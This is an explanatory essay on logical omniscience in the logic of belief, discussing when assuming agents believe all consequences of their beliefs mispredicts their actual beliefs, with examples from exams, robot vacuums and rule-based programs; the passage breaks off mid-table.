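# When assuming logical omniscience makes predictions about an agent's beliefs wrong

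## What logical omniscience is and why it is assumed

Logical omniscience is the property of believing every logical truth and every logical consequence of what one believes. No person or computer has it. Modellers in philosophy, economics and computer science still routinely assume that agents have it, because they can then start from a short list of an agent's beliefs and calculate the rest, but some of the resulting predictions are plainly false.

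Suppose a student believes all the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Her logic exam asks her to mark twenty sentences of arithmetic true or false, and the axioms either prove or refute each one. Every right answer therefore follows from things she believes. A modeller who assumes logical omniscience has to predict that she will score twenty out of twenty, however little she has practised, and has to predict the same for everyone else taking the exam who believes the axioms. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, calls it an absurd consequence of the standard logic of knowledge that anyone who knows these axioms knows all their theorems.

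The modeller's initial list was correct, since the student does believe the axioms. The errors were among the derived beliefs, which the modeller ascribed because they follow, in some logic, from beliefs already on the list. Ascribing a belief that the agent does not have is called over-ascription, and the modeller did this many times in the exam example.

### Belief as truth in every possible world

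The step from the list to its consequences is built into the usual definition of belief, which goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Hintikka's idea was that to know or believe something is to rule out possibilities. Someone who has not looked outside leaves open some situations in which it is raining and some in which it is dry; a glance at the window eliminates one kind. Logicians call these situations possible worlds, and each world settles every sentence as true or false in accordance with the laws of logic. The worlds that an agent's beliefs leave open are the worlds accessible to her. The definition then takes one line:

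> An agent believes *p* if and only if *p* is true in every world accessible to her.

It follows almost immediately that the agent's beliefs are closed under the logic, meaning that they include everything the logic derives from them. So if the agent believes *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, and these sentences together entail *q*, the agent also believes *q*.

1. By the definition, all of *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ are true in every accessible world.
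2. Entailment means that any world in which *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ are all true is a world in which *q* is true.
3. So *q* is true in every accessible world, and by the definition the agent believes *q*.

With no premises, the same argument shows that she believes every logical truth. The argument applies however long the proof of *q* is and whether or not anyone has found it. *Resource-bounded inference with three-valued neighborhood semantics* (Klassen, 2015) reduces the model to one rule, which has no way to represent effort: a set of belief statements entails that the agent believes *q* exactly when the sentences she believes entail *q* in classical logic.

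A person can be logically omniscient about a small enough domain. Parikh imagines Jill, who has opinions about just three sentences, *p*, *q* and *r*. She believes *p*, and she believes that *q* and *r* are either both true or both false. Of the eight ways of assigning truth and falsity to the three sentences, only two fit her beliefs: all true, or *p* true and the others false. Jill can evaluate any compound of *p*, *q* and *r* in both cases. She believes it if it is true in both, disbelieves it if it is false in both, and otherwise suspends judgement. She is logically omniscient about this domain, though Parikh adds that she has to do the calculations and cannot just consult her beliefs.

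### The assumptions inside the assumption

The term "logical omniscience" covers several conditions. *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* (Jago, 2006) lists seven closure conditions, several of which overlap. The table below includes three of them, adds the step from two separate beliefs to a belief in their conjunction, and ends with introspection, which is usually assumed along with the rest.

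| Assumption | What it says | Someone who does not fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in all tautologies | If *p* is a logical truth, the agent believes *p* | A reader facing a valid formula forty lines long |
| Closure under believed implication | If she believes *p* and believes "if *p* then *q*", she believes *q* | A driver who believes that it is Sunday and that the garage closes on Sundays, and sets off for the garage |
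| Closure under logical equivalence | If *p* and *q* are logically equivalent and she believes *p*, she believes *q* | A doctor who accepts "every guest who drank fell ill" and hesitates over "no guest who escaped illness drank" |
| Closure under conjunction | If she believes *p* and believes *q*, she believes "*p* and *q*" | An author who stands by each sentence of her book and expects a mistake somewhere in it |
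| Introspection | If she believes *p*, she believes that she believes it; if she does not, she believes that she does not | A man who sincerely denies a prejudice that he has |

(Jago uses "closure under conjunction" for the opposite step, from believing "*p* and *q*" to believing each part. That is a good deal easier to live up to.)

Closure under entailment from any number of premises implies the first four rows, so the possible-worlds definition does too. Equivalence is particularly hard for that definition because two equivalent sentences are true in exactly the same worlds, so the model cannot describe an agent who believes one and doubts the other. Tautologies cause a different problem. Solaki (2017), in *Steps out of Logical Omniscience*, uses the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which was an open problem when she wrote. If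 mathematical truths hold in all possible worlds, the model implies that every agent already knew whether the conjecture was true.

The closure argument above works for any accessibility relation, but introspection requires a particular kind. Suppose the relation is transitive, meaning that whatever is accessible from an accessible world is itself accessible. If the agent believes *p*, then *p* holds in every world accessible from any world she leaves open. She therefore believes *p* in each world she leaves open, so she believes that she believes it. Introspection about beliefs she lacks needs a further condition, that any two worlds accessible from the same world are accessible from each other. A modeller can therefore drop introspection and keep omniscience. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness* (2025) does the reverse, giving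 a logic that avoids omniscience and leaves introspection largely in place.

When an agent's beliefs are inconsistent, the model over-ascribes beliefs without limit. No possible world makes both *p* and "not *p*" true, so an agent who believes both has no accessible worlds. Every sentence is then vacuously true in all of them, which implies that she believes everything. The version of the model that logicians usually adopt for belief avoids this result by ruling out inconsistent beliefs, but real people have them. They don't go on to conclude that pigs fly, because they don't draw all the consequences of what they believe, a limitation Parikh welcomes ("thank heaven for a lack of logical omniscience!").

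*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) says logicians must balance how far a model idealises its agents against how much logical ability it leaves them. It is easy to forget that agents need some logical ability. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that she needs a coat whenever it rains, will normally take a coat. A model that dropped everything in the table would fail to predict this, and would be wrong about people more often than the model it replaced.

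### Omniscience in a weaker logic

So far this section has used classical logic, the kind textbooks teach first. But closure is always relative to a logic, and an agent can believe everything that follows from its beliefs in a weaker logic without believing everything that follows in classical logic.

In 1984 the computer scientist Hector Levesque tried to describe the beliefs that agents really hold by replacing possible worlds with "situations", in which a sentence need not be simply true or false. Klassen shows that the resulting logic is weaker, since an agent may believe *p* and "not *p*, or *q*" without believing *q*. This is possible because some situation supports both *p* and "not *p*" while *q* is false there. Moshe Vardi, whom Klassen quotes, objected in 1986 that Levesque's agents were still perfect reasoners in relevance logic, a logic in which a contradiction does not entail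 everything, and that real agents seem no more able to reason perfectly in relevance logic than in classical logic. Vardi's objection seems right, and it applies widely, because removing rules of inference limits which conclusions an agent can reach but not how many steps she can take to reach them.

For some artificial agents, though, the weak logic is the correct description. In *Computationally grounded account of belief and awareness for AI agents*, Alechina and Logan discuss programs that repeatedly apply if-then rules to a store of facts until nothing new comes out. If the process finishes quickly, it may be accurate to model such a program as believing everything its own rules yield. Its internal logic, the set of inference rules it actually runs, does little more than apply a general rule to a particular case and draw the conclusion. Closure under classical logic would add endless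 tautologies that the program cannot produce. Without qualification, "logical omniscience" means closure under classical logic.

### Explicit and implicit belief

The possible-worlds definition makes no mistake about the student if "the agent knows *q*" is read as "*q* follows from what the agent knows". Hintikka mentioned this reading in 1962, though he did not favour it. Levesque adopted it and introduced the terms still used today. An agent's explicit beliefs are the ones she actively holds, and her implicit beliefs are whatever follows from those. The student explicitly believes the axioms and the theorems she has worked out or memorised, and she implicitly believes the other theorems.

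On this reading, closure is true by definition, so exam results can't refute it, and it doesn't predict them. The student's answers depend on her explicit beliefs, and a modeller who predicts them from her implicit beliefs has confused the two. Jago endorses Vardi's corresponding point about logic, that even if the idealised notion is legitimate, we still need a logic of explicit knowledge.

Researchers disagree about how to define explicit knowledge in terms of implicit knowledge. In a well-known proposal by Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, an agent explicitly knows whatever she implicitly knows and is aware of. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge* also requires implicit knowledge and awareness, but does not treat them as sufficient. This fits the student well enough, since she may fully understand a sentence that the axioms prove and still have no opinion on it.

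### What the idealisation buys

Modellers know all this and mostly assume omniscience anyway. Their reasons are not bad ones.

The assumption keeps the mathematics simple. One clause defines belief, and the modeller can add or remove principles such as introspection one at a time by adjusting the pattern of accessibility. Theorems establish exactly which principles go with which pattern. The assumption also reduces the data a modeller needs. Jill's three sentences generate 256 logically distinct claims, and with closure her two stated beliefs fix her attitude to all of them: she believes 64, disbelieves 64 and suspends judgement on 128. Without closure, the modeller would have to find out which of the 256 she had considered, in what order, and what she remembered of the results. For the exam, the modeller would need a record of what the student had practised and how quickly she works, which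 is often unavailable.

The idealisation is harmless in some applications, as Jago grants. Jago also notes that computer scientists have tended to abstract from the computational limits of real agents. Alechina and Logan describe a simple program that only checks whether it believes *p* or believes "not *p*", where *p* might be the proposition that there is an obstacle to the left. If the modeller is right about which of these the program believes, the extra tautologies the model ascribes to it don't affect its choices, so the assumption yields no false prediction among those the modeller needs. But Alechina and Logan regard such programs as relatively trivial, and warn that for less trivial ones, assuming closure can lead to incorrect ascriptions of belief.

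### Hintikka's defence

Hintikka's reason for assuming logical omniscience went beyond convenience. He accepted that people fail to draw consequences, but argued in 1962 that his rules describe when denying knowledge is "indefensible", not what people would say they know. Suppose a man knows *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, which together entail *q*, but denies knowing *q*. Someone could take him through an argument that he would be willing to accept, and it would then be irrational for him to persist in the denial. This is what Hintikka meant by "indefensible". In his logic, the claim that knowing the premises entails knowing *q* means that denying knowledge of *q* would be indefensible in this sense.

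Jago objects that the account fails in both directions if it depends on what the man would accept. Almost anyone will accept that nothing is red all over and green all over at once, yet Hintikka's logic does not imply that everyone knows this, because the claim is not a truth of logic. Conversely, some entailments involve sentences too long for any physical agent to parse, and some arguments use steps that a convinced intuitionist (a logician who rejects certain classical rules) would refuse. Hintikka could repair the definition by requiring only that a proof of *q* exists, regardless of who would accept it. But he would then be claiming that people count as knowing *q* because *q* is provable from what they know, which is the principle he needed to defend. By 1975 Hintikka had changed his mind. He held that people do fail to know consequences of what they know, and he blamed the assumption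 that every world an agent leaves open is logically possible.

### Stalnaker's doubt

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker returned to the question in *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I* (1991). Solaki draws on that paper and a later one by Yap to set out the ways of interpreting the idealisation that might justify it.

On one reading, assuming logical omniscience is like assuming a frictionless plane in physics. The model ignores limits on memory and attention, and describes where an agent's reasoning would settle without them. Solaki replies that there is no reason to think reasoning ever settles, since new information keeps arriving. The student's exam also ends after an hour, so knowing what she would believe with unlimited time is of little use.

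Omniscience can also be read as a simplification that is useful enough to justify its errors. Solaki thinks the gap between real and ideal agents is too wide for that. She may well be right as a general verdict on models meant to describe people, but the size of the error surely varies from one use to the next, as the cases of Jill and the student show.

The model might instead be normative, describing what a rational agent ought to believe. Stalnaker reports the view that a rational agent should believe that some of her own beliefs are false. If her beliefs are closed under conjunction, she must also believe the conjunction of all of them, which contradicts that belief. So it is not obvious that even an ideal reasoner ought to be logically omniscient. Hintikka himself wrote in 1962 that logic determines which conclusions we may draw, not which ones we ought to draw. In any case, a norm is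 the wrong basis for predicting beliefs, because the fact that the student ought to mark sentence fourteen true is no evidence that she will.

Stalnaker's deepest doubt was whether the simplification could be harmless in a logic of knowledge. In a passage that Klassen quotes, he observed that information processing and computation make no sense as activities of a deductively omniscient agent, because she has nothing left to work out. Yet these activities are essential to rationality, and he found it hard to see what purpose a logic of knowledge could serve if it could ignore them without loss. Alechina and Logan make the same complaint from an engineering perspective, objecting that closure implies that deliberation takes no time.

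A strategy associated with Stalnaker keeps the possible-worlds model and tries to explain away apparent failures of logical omniscience. It treats ignorance of mathematics as ignorance about what sentences mean, and treats ordinary minds as fragmented, holding separate bodies of belief that they do not always bring together. *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* argues that this strategy fails on any version of fragmentation short of an extreme one. Models that use probabilities in place of plain belief face the same difficulty. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that standard Bayesianism assumes that everything an agent believes is instantly accessible to her, and he is unsure whether any model can drop this assumption without including details of how the agent's mind works.

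Stalnaker was asking what a general logic of knowledge is for, and his doubt on that question is hard to answer. A modeller with only one forecast to make needs less from such a logic. Jill, given a minute, will probably agree that if *q* is true then so is *r*. The student probably won't get all twenty sentences right in an hour, though she might get the first three, and might get the rest by the end of the year. The same assumption underlies all of these forecasts, so it is more useful to ask whether it is harmless for a particular prediction, about a particular agent at a particular time, than whether it is harmless in general.

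## Deciding what counts as the agent's actual beliefs

A prediction about an agent's beliefs can be wrong only if there is some fact about what the agent believes. The student's exam answers are good enough evidence of what she believes. If she marks sentence fourteen false, the modeller who predicted "true" was wrong. Other agents' beliefs are easier to dispute. *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026) describes a robotic vacuum cleaner that turns towards the kitchen when its battery light comes on. An observer might explain this by saying that the robot believes its docking station is in the kitchen. The engineer who built it might answer that its memory contains nothing about docking stations. They could agree about all of the robot's wiring and movements and still disagree about whether it has this belief, because they have different standards for what a belief is.

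Researchers have judged what an agent believes by what its memory contains, by which possibilities its memory rules out, and by how well attributing beliefs to it predicts its behaviour. An agent can hold a belief by one of these standards and lack it by another, so a modeller has to choose a standard before asking whether assuming logical omniscience attributes a belief the agent doesn't have.

### Reading beliefs off the agent's memory

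Alechina and Logan look inside the agent. Their construction, from 2010, goes as follows.

1. A state of the whole system is a list (*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, *e*), where *s*ᵢ is the local state of agent *i* and *e* is the state of the environment. The environment makes each basic proposition, such as "it is warm outside", true or false.
2. A local state consists of finitely many memory locations, each of which can hold one of finitely many values. One location might hold the output of a temperature sensor, a whole number from −50 to 50.
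3. The modeller fixes a translation from values to beliefs. For each state, it gives a set of basic propositions and negations of basic propositions. If the sensor's location holds 20, the translation might give "the outside temperature is 20 °C".
4. The agent believes *p* in a state if and only if *p* is in the set that the translation gives for that state.

Grounded ascription means ascribing a belief to an agent because its internal state has a specified feature, using a fixed translation from features to beliefs. It works even for an agent that keeps no list of beliefs, since every program has some kind of memory.

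The translation can be coarse. A modeller could map all thirty readings above 20 to the single belief that it is warm. If the sensor fails and its location has no value, the agent may have no belief about the temperature. The translation also ignores the actual weather, as it should, since an account of belief has to allow for error. If someone holds a lighter under the sensor until it shows 50, the agent mistakenly believes that it is 50 °C outside.

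Grounded ascription also allows contradictory beliefs. Suppose the agent has two sensors, one in the sun showing 26 and one in the shade showing 17, and the translation takes any reading above 20 to "it is warm" and any other reading to "it is not warm". The agent then believes both that it is warm and that it is not warm. Grounded ascription adds nothing further, whereas closure under classical logic would add every other sentence. Alechina and Logan point out that even the contradiction depends on how the agent's program uses the readings. If the program works with beliefs about the sensors rather than the weather, the agent believes that one sensor shows 26 and the other shows 17, which is consistent.

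The best argument for this standard is that it lets people prove things about real programs. Alechina and Logan describe a vacuum-cleaning agent written in SimpleAPL, a small programming language in which each agent has explicit lists of beliefs and goals. The agent believes whatever is on its belief list and makes no inferences. It has two rooms to clean, cleaning either one drains its battery, and its rules send it to room 2 to recharge. Alechina and Logan used automated theorem provers to show that if the agent starts out believing that it is in room 1 with a charged battery, and has the goal of cleaning both rooms, then after three passes through its program it will believe that both rooms are clean. They add that researchers who officially define belief by possible worlds inevitably treat it as membership of a list too when they check actual agent programs.

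The weak point is the translation from an agent's internal states to beliefs. In SimpleAPL, the programmer has already labelled the beliefs, so there is little to dispute. But two modellers could translate a bare number in a memory location differently, and so ascribe different beliefs to the same machine. How the program uses the number will often show which translation is better. Nobody has a translation of this kind for a human brain.

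### Asking what the agent's state rules out

Hintikka's definition of belief as truth in every accessible world can also be tied to machinery. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge, whom Alechina and Logan quote, had complained that there is usually no precise relationship between the accessibility relation in such a model and any concrete program. Interpreted systems provide one. They use the same lists of local states as above, together with the sequences of states that the system can run through, and define knowledge like this:

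> Agent *i* knows *p* in state *s* if and only if *p* is true in every state of the system in which *i* has the same local state as in *s*.

An agent's only information is its local state, so it cannot distinguish between states in which its local state is the same. Suppose a program sets a variable to "Paid" whenever the agent pays a bill, and at no other time. The agent has paid in every state where the variable is "Paid", so in those states it knows that it has paid, as we would intuitively expect.

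Work on robots in the 1980s gave this definition a good rationale. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, contrasted two accounts of what it means for a machine to know a fact. On the usual view, the machine stores a sentence expressing the fact, or other sentences from which a suitable logic can derive it. Rosenschein's alternative, the situated-automata approach, analyses knowledge as a relation between the states of the machine and its environment over time. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, defined what a machine knows as whatever holds in every state of the environment consistent with the machine's internal state.

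Suppose a robot has a single bit of memory that is on only when there is an obstacle within 30 centimetres. When the bit is on, the robot knows that there is an obstacle within 30 centimetres. It also knows, without inferring it, that there is one within 40 centimetres, because the bit is never on unless that is true too. Its knowledge is closed under logic because a signal that guarantees *p* also guarantees whatever *p* entails. Designers can use this by describing in a logic of knowledge what the robot should know and do, and then compiling the description into a digital machine. According to the overview *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, such a machine provably responds within a time limit and contains no symbolic expressions.

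*The Logical Omniscience of Reactive Systems* (Seel, 1991) examines omniscience in agents built to respond quickly to their surroundings, usually without an explicit model of the world. Seel imagines an outside observer who knows the rules governing how the agent and the things around it behave, but cannot see their private internal states. Many possible histories fit what the observer sees at first, and later events rule some of them out. Whatever the remaining histories agree on counts as known. If they disagree about what the agent will do next, the agent may well guess wrong, since it may have no more information than the observer. Once the remaining histories always agree about what the agent will do in a certain kind of situation, the observer can say that the agent has learned how to behave there.

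The surviving histories serve as Hintikka's possible worlds, so the agent's knowledge is closed under logic. Seel doesn't see this as a problem, because the agent "satisfies the logic, but doesn't use it", and the observer does any long chains of deduction. On his view, closure therefore has no implications for the agent's performance. The argument is sound within its limits, but it makes derived knowledge of this kind no better than implicit belief for predicting performance. Seel also concedes that the real problem is people, whose knowledge of mathematics he would leave to future theories of society.

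Alechina and Logan argue that interpreted systems only appear to be grounded. Suppose that an agent's present local state occurs in just one state of the whole system, *s*₀, and that only *s*₁ can follow *s*₀. For any *q* that is true in *s*₁, "*q* will be true in the next state" is true in *s*₀. Since *s*₀ is the only state compatible with the agent's memory, the agent knows that *q* will be true next.

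For example, a deterministic simulation of a house might contain a robot that counts its wheel turns. The count reaches 4,000 only once, just before a kettle boils in another room. At that moment the robot "knows" that the kettle is about to boil, which is odd because it has no sensor for kettles and no rule that mentions them. If the modeller adds another possible run in which someone has unplugged the kettle, the robot no longer "knows" this, even though nothing about the robot has changed.

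Rosenschein could reply that the count does carry this information, and that someone who knew the whole system could read it off. I think that's right, but the robot can't use the information, which is why information is a poor substitute for belief. Alechina and Logan add that the definition is roundabout, because the modeller decided at the outset that the agent's knowledge depends on its memory, and then has to examine every state of the system in which the agent has that memory to find out what the agent knows.

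This definition also cannot represent mistaken beliefs. An agent knows only what is true in every state that matches its present memory, and the actual state is always one of these, so the agent never knows anything false. The robot with two conflicting sensors, for example, cannot know both *p* and "not *p*". To represent mistaken belief, the modeller has to exclude the actual state from those the agent considers possible, and needs some further reason for choosing which states to keep.

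### Judging by behaviour

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, proposed ascribing beliefs to an agent when doing so successfully predicts its behavior, without making any claims about its memory. His main example is a computer that plays chess. An opponent could in principle predict its next move from physics or by following its program, but the best chess programs of the day were already too complex for even their designers to follow. Dennett therefore advised working out the most rational move for a player with the machine's information and goals, and expecting that move. He called this the intentional stance. It involves ascribing beliefs and desires to the machine, but Dennett said that his definition left open whether the machine really had them.

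Ascribing beliefs to an agent almost immediately involves assuming closure, meaning that the agent also believes what follows from its beliefs. Suppose a mouse can see a cat on its left and cheese on its right. We expect it to go right. Dennett points out that this prediction relies on the mouse believing that a cat is on its left, believing that it should avoid the left if a cat is there, and concluding that it should avoid the left. If we ascribed those two beliefs without the conclusion, we could not rule out the mouse doing something utterly stupid, and the ascription would have no predictive power. This is a much better reason for assuming closure than mathematical convenience, but it only supports closure under inferences about as simple as the mouse's.

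Predicting an agent's behavior successfully doesn't settle how the agent works inside. We could say that the mouse believes the conditional about cats, or that it has a rule taking it straight from seeing a cat on the left to avoiding the left. Dennett says we are free to choose either description for the purposes of prediction. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011, first published in 1981) recounts a similar example of Dennett's, with two robots built to act like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely resemble Mary's, while Sally produces the same actions by a quite different method. Someone who takes the intentional stance will ascribe the same beliefs to all three, even though Sally's delays and mistakes may not match Mary's.

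Under such a permissive standard, thermostats might count as having beliefs. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests that talk of beliefs is legitimate only where it unifies episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common.

### Can the modeller revise downwards?

Dennett later described the method as starting with perfect rationality and revising downwards "as circumstances dictate". We first assume that people believe everything their beliefs imply, then withdraw the attributions that don't fit. In *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, Jago asks how to make these revisions. They require some measure of rationality that the modeller can lower, and Jago examines two candidates.

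Hintikka measured the difficulty of a sentence by how deeply its quantifiers ("every", "some") are nested. "Everyone has a parent" has a depth of two. An agent with competence *d* recognises every logical truth of depth *d* or less, and may go wrong on deeper ones. Lowering *d* makes the agent less than perfectly rational. But sentences without quantifiers have a depth of zero, so even the least competent agent believes every tautology built from "and", "or" and "not", however long. Competence also varies with the subject. Jago says that a mathematician who has spent months on a theorem can follow very complex reasoning about it, but may be far less able in another field.

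The other candidate is to count steps of justification. The modeller draws a network showing which beliefs support which, and discards those furthest from the evidence. This again assumes that an agent reasons equally far in all directions. The number of steps can also be impossible to determine. If someone believes *p*, *q* and "if *p* then *q*", she may have inferred *q* from the other two, or started with *q* and inferred the conditional. The finished set of beliefs doesn't show which, so the modeller can't say how much reasoning the ascription assumes.

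Jago concludes that downward revision cannot be made to work, and prefers to build up from below, adding inferences only as far as the agent's limited resources allow. He gives two bounds for the result:

- The lower bound is the agent's judgements, meaning the sentences she accepts or assents to. She believes all of these.
- The upper bound is her commitments, meaning everything that follows from what she has judged. As in Hintikka's defence, rejecting one of these is an error, though she may correct it by giving up one of her original judgements instead.

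Commitments need a more careful logic than classical logic, because contradictory judgements should not commit the student to everything. Jago also adds to the lower bound ordinary truths that the student has picked up directly from experience, even if she has never thought about them. Her actual beliefs then lie somewhere between the sentences she would accept now and all the theorems of arithmetic. Jago narrows this wide gap with the principle that we should not ascribe beliefs that an agent could not assent to, given her cognitive limitations.

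Dennett recognized the difficulty in 1971. He granted that no actual system is perfectly rational, so we need not ascribe belief in every logical truth to any system. He then considered the set of inferences that a particular agent can use to get from some beliefs to others. A perfect reasoner's set would contain every valid inference, and the set can't be empty for anything that has beliefs, but Dennett doubted that we could have a reason to choose a particular set in between. He compared choosing one to adding an "Official Tolerance Rule" to chess, under which a game with up to three illegal moves would count as legal. Bad players may make three illegal moves a game without anyone noticing, but they are still playing chess incorrectly. Dennett thought that anyone who wants to predict an agent's mistakes has to stop talking about beliefs and study how the agent works.

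Stich calls this the hard line and thinks it plainly misdescribes how we treat each other. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, he assumes the boy is bad at sums, not that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. Another of his examples is especially awkward for logical omniscience. An engineer called Oscar fails to stop an operation that leads to an explosion. His data entailed an equation that any competent engineer would recognise as a sign of danger, but nobody knew at the time that the data entailed it, because showing this took a theorem that a Cambridge professor proved six months after the accident. A board of inquiry that assumed Oscar believed everything his data entailed would blame him for ignoring a danger he could not have known about.

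In his other, softer reply, Dennett later accepted that people learn from experience what sort of mistakes others make and correct their predictions accordingly, but he insisted that these corrections rest on a framework of rational norms. Stich prefers this reply but sees no need for the norms. He thinks we compare other people with ourselves, not with an ideal reasoner, which would explain why we readily attribute beliefs to people who make familiar mistakes but doubt whether people who make bizarre ones have beliefs at all. Dennett also denied that he meant deductive closure or logical consistency by "rationality". Datteri reports that when asked what he did mean, Dennett answered "I don't say". Datteri objects that an assumption of rationality won't produce precise predictions without more detail.

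These replies show that Dennett doesn't believe anyone is logically omniscient, but they don't answer Jago's objection. Knowing that the student isn't perfectly rational doesn't help a modeller decide which of the twenty exam sentences to ascribe to her. Holding to the ideal is no better. According to *Minimal Rationality*, the conception of rationality that philosophers usually assume is too idealised to apply in any interesting way to actual human beings. If that is right, a standard of belief built on it would make most of what we say about each other's beliefs untrue.

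Still, Jago's objection is to how Dennett arrives at belief ascriptions. The modeller can arrive at them another way, including Jago's, and continue to judge them by how well they predict behaviour.

### One robot, three verdicts

Suppose the vacuum cleaner has a very simple program. Its memory holds its battery level and the type of floor beneath it. When the battery is low, it follows the wall until the floor changes from carpet to tiles, then follows the wall of the tiled room until it touches the charging contacts. The only tiled room is the kitchen. Does the robot believe that its dock is in the kitchen?

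| Standard | The dock is in the kitchen in every state the modeller includes | The modeller includes states where the owner has moved the dock to the hall |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of memory | No | No |
| Indistinguishable states | Yes | No |
| Behaviour | Yes | Yes, for the time being |

If memory is the standard, the ascription is false wherever the dock is, because no combination of battery level and floor type translates to "the dock is in the kitchen." A technician with access to the memory and the translation can check this.

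Under the standard of indistinguishable states, the ascription is false if the robot could have the same memory while the dock was elsewhere. If the modeller includes no such state, the robot counts as knowing where its dock is, but so would a brick. To check the ascription, the modeller has to find out which states the system can actually get into. Because the standard assumes closure, any belief that follows from correctly ascribed beliefs is also correctly ascribed, so the modeller can't use this standard to discover that assuming closure was a mistake.

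Judged by behaviour, ascribing a belief to an agent is wrong if it makes the modeller's predictions worse. The belief that the dock is in the kitchen, together with a desire to recharge, correctly predicts that the robot will head for the kitchen, even on the day after the owner moves the dock, when the belief looks like an ordinary false one. But if the robot keeps circling the kitchen until its battery dies, the ascription stops being useful, since anyone who wanted to recharge would have looked in another room by then. One failed prediction rarely settles the matter, because the modeller can always adjust a different belief or desire. Dennett gives the example of a man standing under a tree. Unless the man wants to stay dry, this is not evidence that he believes it is raining. A critic who accepted the limit proposed for thermostats might say that the robot never had beliefs, since one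 simple mechanism accounts for all its trips to the kitchen.

Which standard to use depends on what the modeller wants to predict. An engineer who needs to guarantee that a warning light never comes on without a fire is asking about information, and can assume closure. Modellers can't read people's memories, so they have to rely on what people say and do, and Jago's bounds at least indicate where to look. When the modeller can inspect a program's memory, grounded ascription is usually best, because it provides a list of beliefs that doesn't depend on the logic being tested. Alechina and Logan allow a belief to be added to the list only if the program actually derives it soon enough for the modeller's purpose.

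The serious mistakes come from changing the standard for belief partway through an argument. Suppose the vacuum cleaner sets a flag in its memory when its charge falls below 15 per cent. The flag guarantees that the charge is also below 20 per cent, so in the information sense the robot knows this too. Suppose also that the program dims the robot's lights only when a second flag, for 20 per cent, is set, but a bug prevents it from ever setting that flag. A modeller who predicts that the robot will dim its lights because it knows its charge is below 20 per cent will be wrong whenever the charge falls below 15 per cent.

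## Comparing derived beliefs with the agent's internal state

A technician could have caught the mistake about the vacuum cleaner's lights by looking in its memory, where the flag for 20 per cent was off. A modeller can make the same comparison for any agent whose beliefs they can check.

In a 2002 conference paper, *Ascribing beliefs to resource bounded agents*, Alechina and Logan asked when a modeller may treat an agent that reasons in a decidable logic as omniscient in that logic. A logic is decidable if a mechanical procedure can settle whether a given conclusion follows. They count the assumption of omniscience as harmless if it does not lead to incorrect predictions about the agent. It is not harmless when the predictions concern what the agent believes now and the agent needs time to derive the consequences of its beliefs.

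On this definition, the same assumption about the same agent can be harmless for one modeller but seriously mislead another, because they need different predictions. Kasbergen (2017) similarly found, in a thesis on the idealisations in logics of knowledge, that a model's research context determines which idealisations are acceptable.

### Listing the predictions that matter

To apply the definition, a modeller has to break her predictions into parts small enough to check. The following procedure is reconstructed from Alechina and Logan's argument, in different words.

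1. List the pairs (*φ*, *t*) that matter, where *φ* is a sentence, *t* is a time, and some prediction depends on whether the agent believes *φ* at *t*.
2. For each pair, work out whether the derived set at *t* contains *φ*. The derived set consists of the beliefs the modeller started from and everything she ascribes because it follows from them.
3. For each pair, find out whether the agent actually believes *φ* at *t*, by grounded ascription if its memory is open to inspection.
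4. Call the assumption harmless if the two answers agree for every pair on the list.

If *Q* is the list, *D*ₜ the derived set at *t* and *A*ₜ the set of the agent's actual beliefs at *t*, the criterion is:

> The assumption is harmless for *Q* if and only if, for every (*φ*, *t*) in *Q*, *φ* is in *D*ₜ exactly when *φ* is in *A*ₜ.

For an agent that answers questions, the list contains each question it will face and the time it will face it. The student's exam gives twenty such pairs, all within the same hour. For a program that acts, the modeller can read the code and note every point where it checks for a belief. Some checks test whether a belief is missing. For example, a billing program might send a reminder unless it has a record of payment. If the modeller wrongly ascribes to it the belief that the customer has paid, she will expect no reminder, but the program will send one.

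The modeller assigns the times, and the agent need not be aware of them. *A Preliminary Excursion into Step-logics* models reasoning one step at a time. In its simplest system, the agent reasons in propositional logic and does not know about the steps, which are recorded only in the modeller's formalism. The agent's beliefs form a finite set that changes as it reasons, so it never holds all their consequences at once.

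Requiring agreement on every pair is slightly stricter than requiring correct predictions of behaviour. If a modeller ascribes two independent reasons for stopping to a robot and is wrong about one, the robot will still stop because of the other. Someone who cares only about whether the robot stops can tolerate this error if she knows the other reason will be present whenever she relies on it.

Deriving an agent's beliefs can still be useful when the test involves reading them from its memory, because the modeller doesn't have to read them on every run. She can compare the derived beliefs with those in memory on some recorded runs, or prove something about the program in advance, and then rely on the assumption of logical omniscience for runs she never inspects.

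### Four facts and three rules

Suppose a delivery company runs a program that can hold four beliefs:

- *a*: the river is above 3 metres.
- *b*: the bridge is under water.
- *c*: the van has to take the ring road.
- *d*: the five o'clock delivery will be late.

The program starts with *a* in memory. Its three rules derive *b* from *a*, *c* from *b* and *d* from *c*. At each tick it applies one rule, stores the conclusion and keeps everything already in memory. The rules are part of the program and don't count as beliefs. A modeller who treats the program as omniscient in its own logic assumes that at each tick it believes everything in its memory and everything that can be derived from it with the three rules.

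| Tick | Beliefs in memory | Beliefs after closure under the rules | Over-ascribed beliefs | Number over-ascribed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *a* | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | *b*, *c*, *d* | 3 |
| 1 | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | *c*, *d* | 2 |
| 2 | *a*, *b*, *c* | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | *d* | 1 |
| 3 | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | none | 0 |

There are sixteen pairs of a fact and a tick (four of each), and the modeller is right about ten of them. That may be enough or useless, depending on the question she wants to answer.

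| Question about the program | Answer from closure | True answer |
|---|---|---|
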